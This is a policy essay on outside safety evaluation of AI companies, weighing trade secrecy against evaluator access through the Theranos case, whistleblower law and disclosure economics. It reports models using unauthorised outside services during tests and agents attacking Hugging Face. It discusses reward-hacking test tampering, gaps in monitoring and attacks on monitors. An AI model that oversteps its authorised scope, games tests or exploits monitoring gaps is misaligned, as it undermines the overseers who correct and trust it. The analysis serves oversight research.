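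The UK institute deliberately gave models internet access so they could look for tools as a real attacker would, but did not explicitly tell them which uses were allowed. It identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services in ways the institute had not authorised. OpenAI says the institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

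These incidents are good evidence that outside tests need better isolation and supervision. But the companies shared responsibility for some of the failures, so it would be unfair to treat the incidents simply as evidence against evaluators. Bringing all testing in-house would not obviously be safer, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same summer in an incident separate from these outside evaluations.

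The incidents also don't support the leak argument. In the tests, models gained access to other people's systems, but no evaluator passed a company's secrets to a competitor. A company could reasonably respond by requiring a secure test environment and a clear point at which the evaluator must stop. OpenAI announced a review along those lines, covering internet access, isolation, monitoring and incident reporting. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts from beyond the period in which they occurred. Neither company responded to the security failures by ending outside testing.

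### When a secret is also evidence of risk

A company can usually protect secrets unrelated to safety without hindering an evaluator. The conflict is over information that rivals want and that outsiders need in order to judge the danger. Before weighing the company's interest in secrecy against the outsiders' need, it helps to ask whether the information is really secret, because a company has little to lose by labelling too much confidential.

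In a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, the music publisher Concord Music (2025) and its co-plaintiffs quoted the judge as saying there was clearly "an issue" of "over-designation", meaning that a party had marked too much material as highly confidential. The quotation comes from Anthropic's opponents and concerns trial documents, not a safety review. But METR found a similar problem in 2026. Anthropic had marked a redaction as intellectual property, although the passage contained none.

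Training methods have the best claim to secrecy because they are expensive to discover and a competitor could use a good one immediately. They are also important evidence of risk, because what training rewards may teach a model to deceive or to pursue the wrong goal. The weakest premise of the leak argument in this case is that no safeguard is good enough. An evaluator can examine the method in confidence and publish a conclusion about its effects.

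Suppose a company trains a coding model by rewarding it when its code passes tests, and the model learns to tamper with the tests. An evaluator could report that tampering became more common during training without revealing the reward formula or the mix of tasks. Rivals would learn that this type of training can encourage cheating. That warning might save them money, which is a loss to the company that paid to discover the problem, but everyone else benefits if they don't repeat the mistake.

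The safeguard works less well if the dangerous method is also unusually effective. If the evaluator reported that tampering had increased along with a large jump in ability, competitors would have a reason to try the method despite the warning. The company might then have a fair case for withholding part of the conclusion as well as the technical details.

The pace of a company's internal progress is harder to defend as a secret, at least in outline. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported to a general audience METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before. The leak argument's weakest premise here is that disclosing the figure would do serious harm, since a competitor can't copy a rate of improvement and Anthropic itself let METR publish it.

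A more troubling possibility is that rivals who learn how fast a competitor is moving will speed up themselves. But the headline figure would have this effect whether or not Anthropic redacted the evidence behind it. Redaction makes more sense for evidence that reveals how the company achieved the speed, such as how it divides computing power between projects, than for a measurement that only helps outsiders check METR's arithmetic.

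Investors also want to know how fast AI is progressing. Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing about a week before METR published. A finding of rapid progress could attract buyers, but it was also awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Because the same report can both help and hurt the company, the decision to publish or redact a figure doesn't prove whether the company was being candid.

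Gaps in monitoring are sensitive mainly for security reasons. Competitors gain little from learning that a company's monitoring system misses a certain kind of misbehaviour, so the premise that this information has commercial value is weak. But an attacker inside or outside the company could gain a great deal from it, as could a misaligned AI agent that came across a description of the gap. The case for secrecy is therefore strong until the gap is closed.

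METR handled its three-week exercise at Anthropic with the risk of leaks in mind. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some METR staff received only a redacted version, according to METR (2026). METR published more detailed findings in May, about two months after first announcing the exercise. In October, it disclosed that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and had found "a number of novel vulnerabilities".

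The public could learn from both announcements that monitoring at two leading companies had gaps, but not how to exploit them. The premise that no safeguard can reduce the risk enough is therefore also weak for monitoring gaps, because the company can repair a gap before the evaluator publishes the details. But the company controls how quickly it makes the repair, so it could delay an embarrassing report by leaving the gap open.

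## What happens to insiders who take warnings outside?

A company that delays an evaluator's report by leaving a monitoring gap open has to trust its employees not to mention the gap. They need such information to do their jobs, so the company can't refuse them access. It has to rely on their contracts and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Theranos threatened two former employees with legal action, and Elizabeth Holmes later admitted in court that one of them had been right about its tests. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, but they deny sharing anything confidential outside the company. US law protects some confidential reports to officials, but it does little to protect an employee who confides in a private evaluator.

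Employees can also report things that an outsider would not think to ask about. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. They added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. An evaluator could have tested the finished models for weeks without learning of the warnings.

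An employee who sees only one part of a company may misjudge a risk, and a few employees, such as the Google engineer Linwei Ding, take secrets for their own benefit. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to control what employees pass on. But a company that punishes every unauthorised conversation will also deter employees from reporting dangers they have noticed.

### Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz

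Cheung was the laboratory associate who testified about the Edison's failed quality-control checks. Shultz also worked at Theranos, where his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board. Both left in 2014 and later spoke to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter who was investigating the company. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, also spoke to Carreyrou. He had warned Holmes before the 2013 launch that the device was not ready, according to Dark Daily's *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Testifies She Made Mistakes*.

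Theranos found out about the investigation before the Journal published anything. In the summer of 2015, a man waited outside Cheung's new workplace and handed her a letter in which the company's lawyers accused her of revealing trade secrets and threatened to sue. Carreyrou later reported that two Theranos lawyers had met Shultz at his grandfather's house and given him a temporary restraining order and a letter accusing him of leaking trade secrets. Shultz refused to sign the statements Theranos wanted, and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

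When prosecutors asked Holmes about Cheung at the trial, she testified that Theranos had hired a law firm and threatened Cheung with litigation, but only to protect its trade secrets, Dark Daily reported. Holmes acknowledged that Cheung's concerns about the technology were correct. "I think I mishandled the entire process of the Wall Street Journal reporting," she said.

Theranos may have had real secrets to protect. Its laboratory staff could have known how the company had modified Siemens machines, and a reporter had no duty to keep that confidential. But Cheung was worried about unreliable results, and a rival couldn't build an analyser just from knowing that Theranos's results were unreliable. If the lawyers had wanted only to protect the engineering, they could have listed the details Cheung must not reveal and told her she was free to discuss whether the results were accurate.

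Cheung emailed a complaint to CMS, the federal laboratory regulator, in September 2015, a few months after she received the threat. The trade-secret argument for refusing outsiders was weakest here, because CMS inspectors already had a legal right to see the laboratory's records. Cheung gave them a reason to inspect and told them what to look for. The inspectors then came unannounced and confirmed that patients were in danger.

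Shultz had once contacted regulators under a false name, evidently because he didn't think it safe to use his own, even with officials. An anonymous complaint is better than none, but officials may find it harder to ask follow-up questions or judge whether the person was in a position to know.

Cheung and Shultz were in their twenties and had little money compared with Theranos. The company could make talking expensive without winning a lawsuit, since Shultz's family spent a fortune just answering the accusation. Other employees who heard about this could reasonably have decided to keep quiet, and there is no way to know how many warnings were withheld as a result.

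### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Neither side disputes these facts.

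According to The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security staff called the three to meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff found that some of the researchers had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, reportedly with disappearing messages turned on. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, METR's partner in that investigation. OpenAI suspected the three of giving him details of its internal model designs.

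The inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra reportedly uses a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to humans. Such a design would be a valuable secret and a safety concern, because evaluators rely on that reasoning. OpenAI had another reason to worry about its staff that autumn, because the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

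Most of the rest is in dispute.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | A pattern of misconduct in handling sensitive information, not safety concerns or speaking out | Balesni believes it was because they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Did they share confidential information outside? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; OpenAI gave no details | No |
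| Were they The Information's source? | It reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace it | No |
| Was METR the reason? | It did not link the firings to METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him it was the way he communicated with METR |
| What did Wang do? | It gave no specific reason in public | She says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email; she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |

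The Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. That organisation may not have been METR. Korbak is the one who named METR as the reason, and he says OpenAI told him so verbally, not in writing. Wang says she was given a reason that had nothing to do with outsiders. OpenAI may have had a good case against one of the three but not against another.

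It's unclear from the Signal messages whether the researchers leaked secrets. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and a safety researcher can discuss plenty with a colleague elsewhere without revealing secrets. But disappearing messages also erase a record that could have cleared the researchers, and a company can reasonably forbid them for conversations about work. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers wrote in a public letter of 8 October that he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI may have disagreed about which details were sensitive.

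OpenAI replied the next day that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It may be unable to describe a leaked design without spreading the secret further, but it could say whether the information concerned a model's design, a safety problem or something else. It could also let the board committee that oversees safety, or an outside lawyer, examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion. Without such a disclosure or review, outsiders can't tell whether there was a serious leak or the company applied a vague rule strictly.

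The vagueness matters most for someone in Korbak's position, who wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Employees who answer an evaluator's questions have to decide many times a day how much context to give. If they can lose their jobs by saying too much and risk nothing by saying too little, they will tell the evaluator less. This would be true even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for firing Korbak, because his successor does not know what they were.

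The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and in November named it as one of its four embedded assessors. Whether the dismissal led to less access is harder to judge, because OpenAI might have limited evaluators' contact with its employees anyway.

Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, led the twenty House Democrats' letter of 29 October. The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire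 whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

Calling the OpenAI researchers "whistleblowers" assumes that they reported wrongdoing or danger, which is what the word usually means. The public accounts mainly describe them talking to other researchers and arguing inside the company for more openness. That may be just as useful to the public, but the law treats it differently.

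OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That disagreement was also partly about what employees may discuss with outsiders, so OpenAI had good reason to make its rules very clear before it brought in more evaluators.

### Whether AI companies' NDAs are illegal

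In an October 2026 podcast interview with The San Francisco Standard, Shultz said that people inside AI companies find it hard to blow the whistle because few laws govern AI. He called the NDAs that many of them sign overbearing and likely illegal (Constantin, 2026, *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are ‘likely illegal’*).

Shultz also said that AI capabilities are not hard to fake, and that investors struggle to tell something new from a thin layer of software on top of ChatGPT. He considers the Theranos investors enablers as well as victims, because they gave Holmes power without checking her claims. This fits Lisa Peterson rather well, but it is harsher than the evidence about Brian Grossman supports, since he did check and Theranos lied to him.

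An NDA is an ordinary contract, and courts enforce many of them, so Shultz can be right only about agreements, or parts of agreements, that stop people from doing what the law entitles them to do. In July 2024, whistleblowers made that accusation against OpenAI, telling the SEC that its severance and nondisclosure terms were illegal, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). Five senators led by Brian Schatz then asked OpenAI about agreements that might have kept employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The whistleblowers' claim is an accusation, not a ruling, but it shows that Shultz was not the first to raise the problem.

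Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress passed this provision in 2016, the year after Theranos threatened Cheung. It would have covered her complaint to CMS but not her conversations with a newspaper reporter.

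An employer must mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with employees. If it doesn't, it loses the right to extra damages and lawyers' fees when it sues an employee who never received the notice, but the omission does not make the NDA illegal. The immunity also does not stop a company from trying to fire an employee for talking to an official, and a fired employee needs some other law to get the job back.

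The requirement of a suspected violation seriously limits protection for AI insiders. Cheung could point to laboratory rules, but an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may not be able to name any law the company has broken. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for better protection in a 2024 open letter. "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Shultz's remark about the lack of AI laws is therefore stronger than his remark about NDAs.

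**Reports to the SEC.** SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA to stop such a report breaks the rule. The rule is the best support for Shultz's view, because a clause requiring employees to get the company's permission before contacting the SEC would very probably be unlawful. The SEC has applied the rule to both private and listed companies.

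The rule covers only securities violations, though a company that lies to investors about its safety record may well commit one. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who knew a published safety claim was false could take the evidence to the SEC. An employee who accepted the company's public statements but thought its monitoring was too weak would find it much harder to fit the complaint under the rule.

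**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, comes closest to protecting warnings about danger itself. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports. Employees can be protected even if the company has done nothing illegal. The same protections cover reports that a developer has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

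SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a problem might not qualify. To be protected, the report must also go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

This could matter to the three OpenAI researchers for reasons that have little to do with METR. They had campaigned inside the company to keep AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. If any of them held a job that SB 53 covers and told a manager about a danger serious enough to qualify, OpenAI could not lawfully fire them for doing so. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway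 for legitimate reasons. OpenAI says it had such reasons, and a lawsuit could force it to disclose them, at least to a judge.

### Whether any of this covers a private evaluator

None of the three laws protects an employee only for sharing information with a private evaluator such as METR, which is not a government agency, the employee's lawyer or part of the employee's company. Section 1833(b) does cover indirect disclosure to an official, so an employee might argue that METR was only passing a report along, but that argument would be risky if the employee intended the report for METR itself.

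An employee has a better defence if the company authorised the conversation, because passing on a secret with the owner's permission is not theft. Korbak might say that his role as METR's contact gave him that permission. OpenAI might answer that it did not cover everything METR wanted to know, or every way of sharing it. The outcome would depend on his instructions, which neither side has made public.

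There are reasonable arguments against extending the legal immunity to disclosures to every private evaluator. A private evaluator who leaks usually faces only a lawsuit, whereas a federal employee risks prosecution. Anyone could also set up an organisation and call it an evaluator, so a law that let employees take secrets to any such group would give a thief like Ding an easy excuse.

But officials are a poor substitute for evaluators if they lack the expertise or legal power to check a warning. Cheung's complaint worked because CMS could send inspectors who understood laboratories and whom Theranos could not lawfully turn away. An AI employee who writes to the California attorney general cannot be sure that anyone will be able to inspect the model. Whistleblower protection could also cover disclosures to evaluators, and most of the leak risk would be avoided if it covered only evaluators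 that the company has already admitted and that have signed an NDA. These evaluators may already see much of the company's confidential material, so explaining it to them would add less risk than disclosing it to a stranger.

A company could also offer this protection without waiting for a law. It could tell employees in writing which evaluators they may speak to and which few subjects are off limits, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. Anthropic has taken a partial step by encouraging its staff to talk to METR's team, but that encouragement doesn't promise that they won't be dismissed. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research is less helpful to a nervous employee, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before hearing a warning from an unapproved employee.

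## What can be concluded from a refusal, and how far does the Theranos comparison hold?

An outsider who cannot get into a company, and whose contacts there are afraid to talk, has only the refusal to go on. A refusal is evidence of a hidden problem only if a company without one would have been more likely to agree. That depends mainly on how much an honest company could lose by letting monitors in, so a refusal means little if leaks are likely and would be damaging, but it means much more if safeguards could easily prevent them. Theranos shows that a company that controls what outsiders see can hide a serious problem for years. The case is much weaker evidence that frontier AI companies are hiding one, because some of them have let evaluators in, and those evaluators have published findings the companies probably did not welcome.

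### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that if sellers can prove good news at no cost, those who have it will disclose it, and buyers will think badly of any seller who does not. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the reasoning, which economists call "unraveling". The firm with the best news discloses it. Buyers then know that a silent firm is not the best, so the second-best firm discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

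Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that this changes if disclosure has a cost. A manager then releases information above some threshold of quality and withholds the rest, as Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*. In a later survey, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia wrote that the most compelling of these costs is arguably the loss from revealing proprietary information, which is the cost the leak argument relies on.

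Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each firm knows its own quality but buyers do not. A firm can prove its quality at a cost c, measured in the same units, and end up with its quality minus c. If it stays silent, buyers value it at the average quality of all silent firms. When every firm below a cut-off t stays silent, that average is t/2. A firm at the cut-off does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

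| Cost of disclosure (c) | Who stays silent | Average quality of silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No one above the very bottom | 0 |
| 0.05 | Firms below 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | Firms below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | Every firm | 0.5 |

With c = 0.2, a firm of quality 0.5 proves its quality and keeps 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 that buyers would pay for a silent firm. A firm of quality 0.3 would keep only 0.1 by doing the same, so it stays silent, and buyers can't tell that it is better than three-quarters of the silent firms.

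The expected loss from a leak, c, is roughly the damage the leak would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. If the damage would be 0.4 and the chance is one in two, c is 0.2. A safeguard that cuts the chance to one in eight lowers c to 0.05. The firm of quality 0.3 now admits the monitor, and only firms of quality below 0.1 still refuse. A company that turns down an evaluator who has offered good safeguards therefore gives outsiders more reason for suspicion than one that refuses when no safeguards exist.

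Some safeguards are already reducing the risk of leaks. In August 2026 the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights, and Google never saw the test questions, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If tests like this become routine, a company will find it harder to refuse one by citing leaks.

Rivals' behaviour also matters because they face much the same risk. Stan reports that Reuters saw a contract which states that the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without company consent. A company that rejects terms its competitors have accepted needs to explain why a leak would hurt it more than them.

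### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that firms tell the truth when they disclose. According to Verrecchia's survey, researchers usually justify this assumption by the risk of lawsuits and damaged careers, but it is less safe for forecasts, which are hard to check. The assumption failed at Theranos, where Holmes put drug companies' logos on favourable reports and she and Balwani gave investors false figures. An investor who worried only about firms withholding information would have been reassured, because Theranos seemed to be disclosing excellent news.

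A company can also tell the truth vaguely. Verrecchia's survey describes a model in which a manager may say earnings will be at least $1 a share, and investors assume the lowest figure that would make the statement true. Readers can treat safety claims the same way. If an AI company says it monitors "most" of its internal AI use, a cautious reader should assume just over half until the company gives a number.

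Buyers in the example also know that the firm knows its own quality. Verrecchia covers a variation, developed by Ronald Dye and others, in which proof is free but the firm may not know its quality. Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that it does. A silent firm then either doesn't know its quality, in which case its expected quality is 0.5, or knows that its quality is low and is hiding it. Buyers who weigh both possibilities value a silent firm at about 0.41, so any firm that knows its quality is below 0.41 stays silent. Silence lowers a firm's value much less here than in the original example, where free proof drove the value of a silent firm to zero.

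Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A company that won't say whether its next model might undermine human control may not know. But it ought to know how many incidents it has recorded and which systems it monitors, so outsiders can reasonably infer more from its silence about those. Theranos could much less plausibly claim ignorance, since its executives knew how little cash was left and how few tests ran on the Edison.

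Firms may also stay silent because they are unsure what their audience wants to hear, a possibility that a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog examines. Unraveling works best when everyone agrees on which news is good, but METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before is good news to some investors and alarming to people who want a slowdown.

The disclosure cost has to be one that an honest company would also bear. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a 1986 accounting paper, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. Information about a hidden defect would fit that definition, because customers would leave if they heard of it. In the worked example, however, c covers only losses beyond those caused by buyers learning the firm's true quality, so it can include the risk that a rival copies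 the company's method but not the embarrassment of failing the test.

Political pressure can also give a company a reason to refuse. When Anthropic kept a model from Britain's AI Security Institute, Semafor reported fears in the UK that reviews of advanced AI would be left to Washington. But the refusal is weak evidence about the model, because the US government's request to withhold new models gave even a company with a very safe model a reason to refuse. Washington has since dropped the request, so a refusal would now be harder to explain.

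### The two cases compared

| Point | Theranos | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret | The company | The company, in some cases within agreed categories |
| Who picks the examiners | Holmes chose which investors to approach, and Theranos wrote its own "independent" validation | Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators |
| What can take the place of an inspection | Staged demonstrations | Benchmark scores and tests of the finished model |
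| What the public can check | One test result at a time, by paying for another test | What released models do, but nothing about unreleased ones |
| Which outsiders got in | Federal inspectors, with a legal right of entry | Evaluators, by invitation |
| The main question | Does the product work? | Is the product dangerous? |
| What courts have found | Fraud by both top executives | No comparable fraud |

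A serious similarity is that the companies choose their own examiners. Reuters reported that experts worry about evaluators' independence for this reason, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found the same doubts, along with questions about how mature the science is. A company can benefit without corrupting anyone, by choosing examiners who already share its outlook or who will want to be invited back.

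Government testing only partly solves this. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so even companies with little other public record of outside access let it test their models. But the agreements are voluntary and mostly concern national security. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but are not independent of the industry, and points out that the centre calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

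Benchmark scores can mislead in somewhat the same way as a demonstration. Cotra points out that when companies report good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to score well on those tests without being aligned. The company may be misled too, whereas Theranos employees knew when a machine was running a routine that tested nothing.

The public's daily use of AI models is a real difference from Theranos, but a smaller one than it looks, because ordinary people used Theranos tests too. According to the Ninth Circuit, one patient testified that a Theranos HIV test came back positive and two later tests showed that she did not have the virus. She could discover the error only by having more tests, whereas someone who asks an AI model for a computer program can run it to see whether it works. Millions of such checks leave no serious doubt that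 the products do much of what their makers advertise.

But people who use a model for work seldom learn whether it would deceive its developer or help with an attack, and they can't try unreleased models. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most capable internal models can be safely released, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If those employees are right, the public can't use the models that most need checking.

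The change in the main question also changes what a dishonest company would say. Holmes overstated what her machine could do, whereas an AI company hiding a danger would deny that its model could, or would, do something it was capable of, and satisfied customers are no evidence against that denial. However, AI companies have to address two audiences with different fears. Verrecchia's survey notes that this can make a company's statements more credible. Exaggerating a model's power may please investors, but it also gives regulators a reason to step in, while Holmes's boasts impressed both investors and retailers.

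Critics already compare Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Holmes, but mostly because of his medical promises. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objects to those he made in a video tied to Anthropic's stock market listing. Viewers understood him to predict cures for cancer and Alzheimer's within ten years. That forecast may be wildly optimistic, but it is public and open to dispute, so it has little to do with secrecy.

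### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for the comparison is that AI companies, like Theranos, have the power to decide what outsiders can check. This holds even if nobody at an AI company is lying. Theranos got away with its claims for years partly because nobody outside had both the right to see its records and the expertise to understand them. AI evaluators have the expertise but still have no right of entry. They also depend on the company for their data, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and a dishonest company could exploit that dependence.

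The clean record in court is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no court had found fraud at Theranos either when Peterson and Mosley invested in 2014.

European rules narrow the gap slightly. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They must also give those evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. But a company is exempt if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it could not find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

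The best argument against the comparison is that Theranos, as Grossman found, deceived people mainly by what it told them, while AI companies have volunteered a fair amount of bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, and Cotra notes that both have reported slowing down some training to improve safety. Some of the candour about what models can do may be explained by the fact that a frightening model is also an impressive one, but that hardly explains the admissions about faulty test environments and late discoveries.

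Theranos is also famous because it was a fraud, so its case doesn't show how often corporate secrecy accompanies deceit. Apple keeps its unreleased products very secret, and few people cite it as a warning. The comparison is therefore a good reason to want better checks on AI companies, but it is weak evidence that any one of them is committing fraud.

### Telling protective secrecy from concealment

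Four signs can help an outsider judge a particular company, though none is proof: whether it names the secret, whether someone independent sees it, whether its public claims agree with what it withholds, and whether it mainly restricts unfavourable findings.

A company protecting a real secret can usually say what kind of thing it is without giving it away, but Theranos gave two answers that identified no secret. *The Big Lesson Silicon Valley Can Learn From the Theranos Scandal* (Marinova, 2018) reports that when a Fortune reporter questioned the company in 2014, it told him that he was "getting into the realm of trade secret". When later asked why it did not run hundreds of tests on its own technology, Theranos issued a statement about "optimizing" its laboratory to suit what patients ordered.

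Anthropic does better here because it labelled its redactions in the sabotage report specifically enough for METR to find a mistake. OpenAI has been much vaguer about the information it says its three dismissed researchers mishandled.

Theranos does badly on letting independent people see its work, since the inspectors who exposed its laboratory's problems came uninvited. Marinova adds that the company reportedly kept its departments from discussing projects with each other, which would have made it hard even for employees to work out what the company as a whole was doing.

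METR has read passages that Anthropic removed from public reports, and OpenAI has agreed to show its evaluators unreleased models. These arrangements are much better than a refusal, although the companies chose who got access. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, access alone is not enough. The evaluator also has to see material that could prove the company wrong.

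A company may keep its methods secret, but it should not use secrecy to support claims that the withheld information contradicts. As Tyler Shultz put it, "Fraud is not a trade secret." Financial documents that Theranos gave Peterson projected a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015. The company reported total income of $1,944,948 to the IRS for that year.

The AI companies have a mixed record on whether their private evidence supports their public claims, but nothing in it is close to the scale of Theranos. METR compared Anthropic's private evidence with its public claims and agreed with the company's conclusions about catastrophic risk, but not with all of its reasoning. House Democrats say OpenAI left employees' warnings about poor monitoring out of its answer to Congress. An omission like that deserves an explanation, but it is not a false statement. Outsiders can rarely make this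 comparison themselves, because they would need to see the withheld material.

Which passages a company removes can be evidence of why it removed them. Suppose half of an evaluator's evidence supports the company's safety claim and half counts against it. If the company removes twenty passages and eighteen of them are unfavourable, it is probably not just protecting trade secrets. Some imbalance can have innocent causes, since a description of a gap in monitoring is both unfavourable and useful to attackers.

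Theranos's secrecy was one-sided in this way, because the company gave investors flattering forecasts instead of accounts. Anthropic let METR publish its unwelcome view that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic also removed evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, and readers can't tell which conclusion that evidence supported.

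A rule that a company sets before it knows the results is easier to trust. Verrecchia's survey distinguishes firms that commit to a disclosure policy in advance from managers who decide once they have the information, and finds that committing in advance is often more efficient. Committing in advance also makes it harder to single out bad news to withhold. Anthropic's newer agreement with METR has this advantage because it limits redactions to set categories.

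Even a rule fixed in advance can hide something important. OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models covers both good and bad results, but the public needs to know about the bad ones more.

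## How can an evaluator check a claim without carrying off the secret?

A company's refusal deserves more suspicion if it turned down good safeguards, and some do exist. An evaluator can work on the company's own machines, choose what to inspect, and leave with little more than a result. Courts, banks and arms inspectors have long used similar rules. In small trials, secure hardware has kept a model secret from its testers and the test secret from the model's owner. But none of these safeguards guarantees that the company's records are complete, and a safety claim based on incomplete records can be badly wrong.

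### Rules for people and premises

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) concedes that evaluators who work in a company's offices will come across more secrets than remote testers do. They may overhear a conversation or see a system unrelated to their assignment. But a company can protect its secrets better on its own premises. A remote evaluator needs login details that a hacker could steal, while an evaluator in the office can use a company laptop in a locked room.

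The main safeguards prevent different leaks, and each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Leak it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Named and vetted staff | A careless evaluator, or one with ties to a rival, gets in | The company may reject a capable critic |
| Company devices and secure rooms | Someone copies files or hacks the evaluator's own computers | The company may be able to read the evaluator's notes and drafts |
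| Access logs | An evaluator browses outside the assignment unnoticed | The company learns what the evaluator suspects |
| Company observers | Someone photographs a screen or copies out a document | Employees speak less freely |
| Ban on working for two companies at once | An evaluator lets slip one company's methods at another | Fewer experts are available, and comparing companies is harder |
| Waiting period before joining a rival | An evaluator uses remembered secrets in a new job | Evaluators are harder to recruit |

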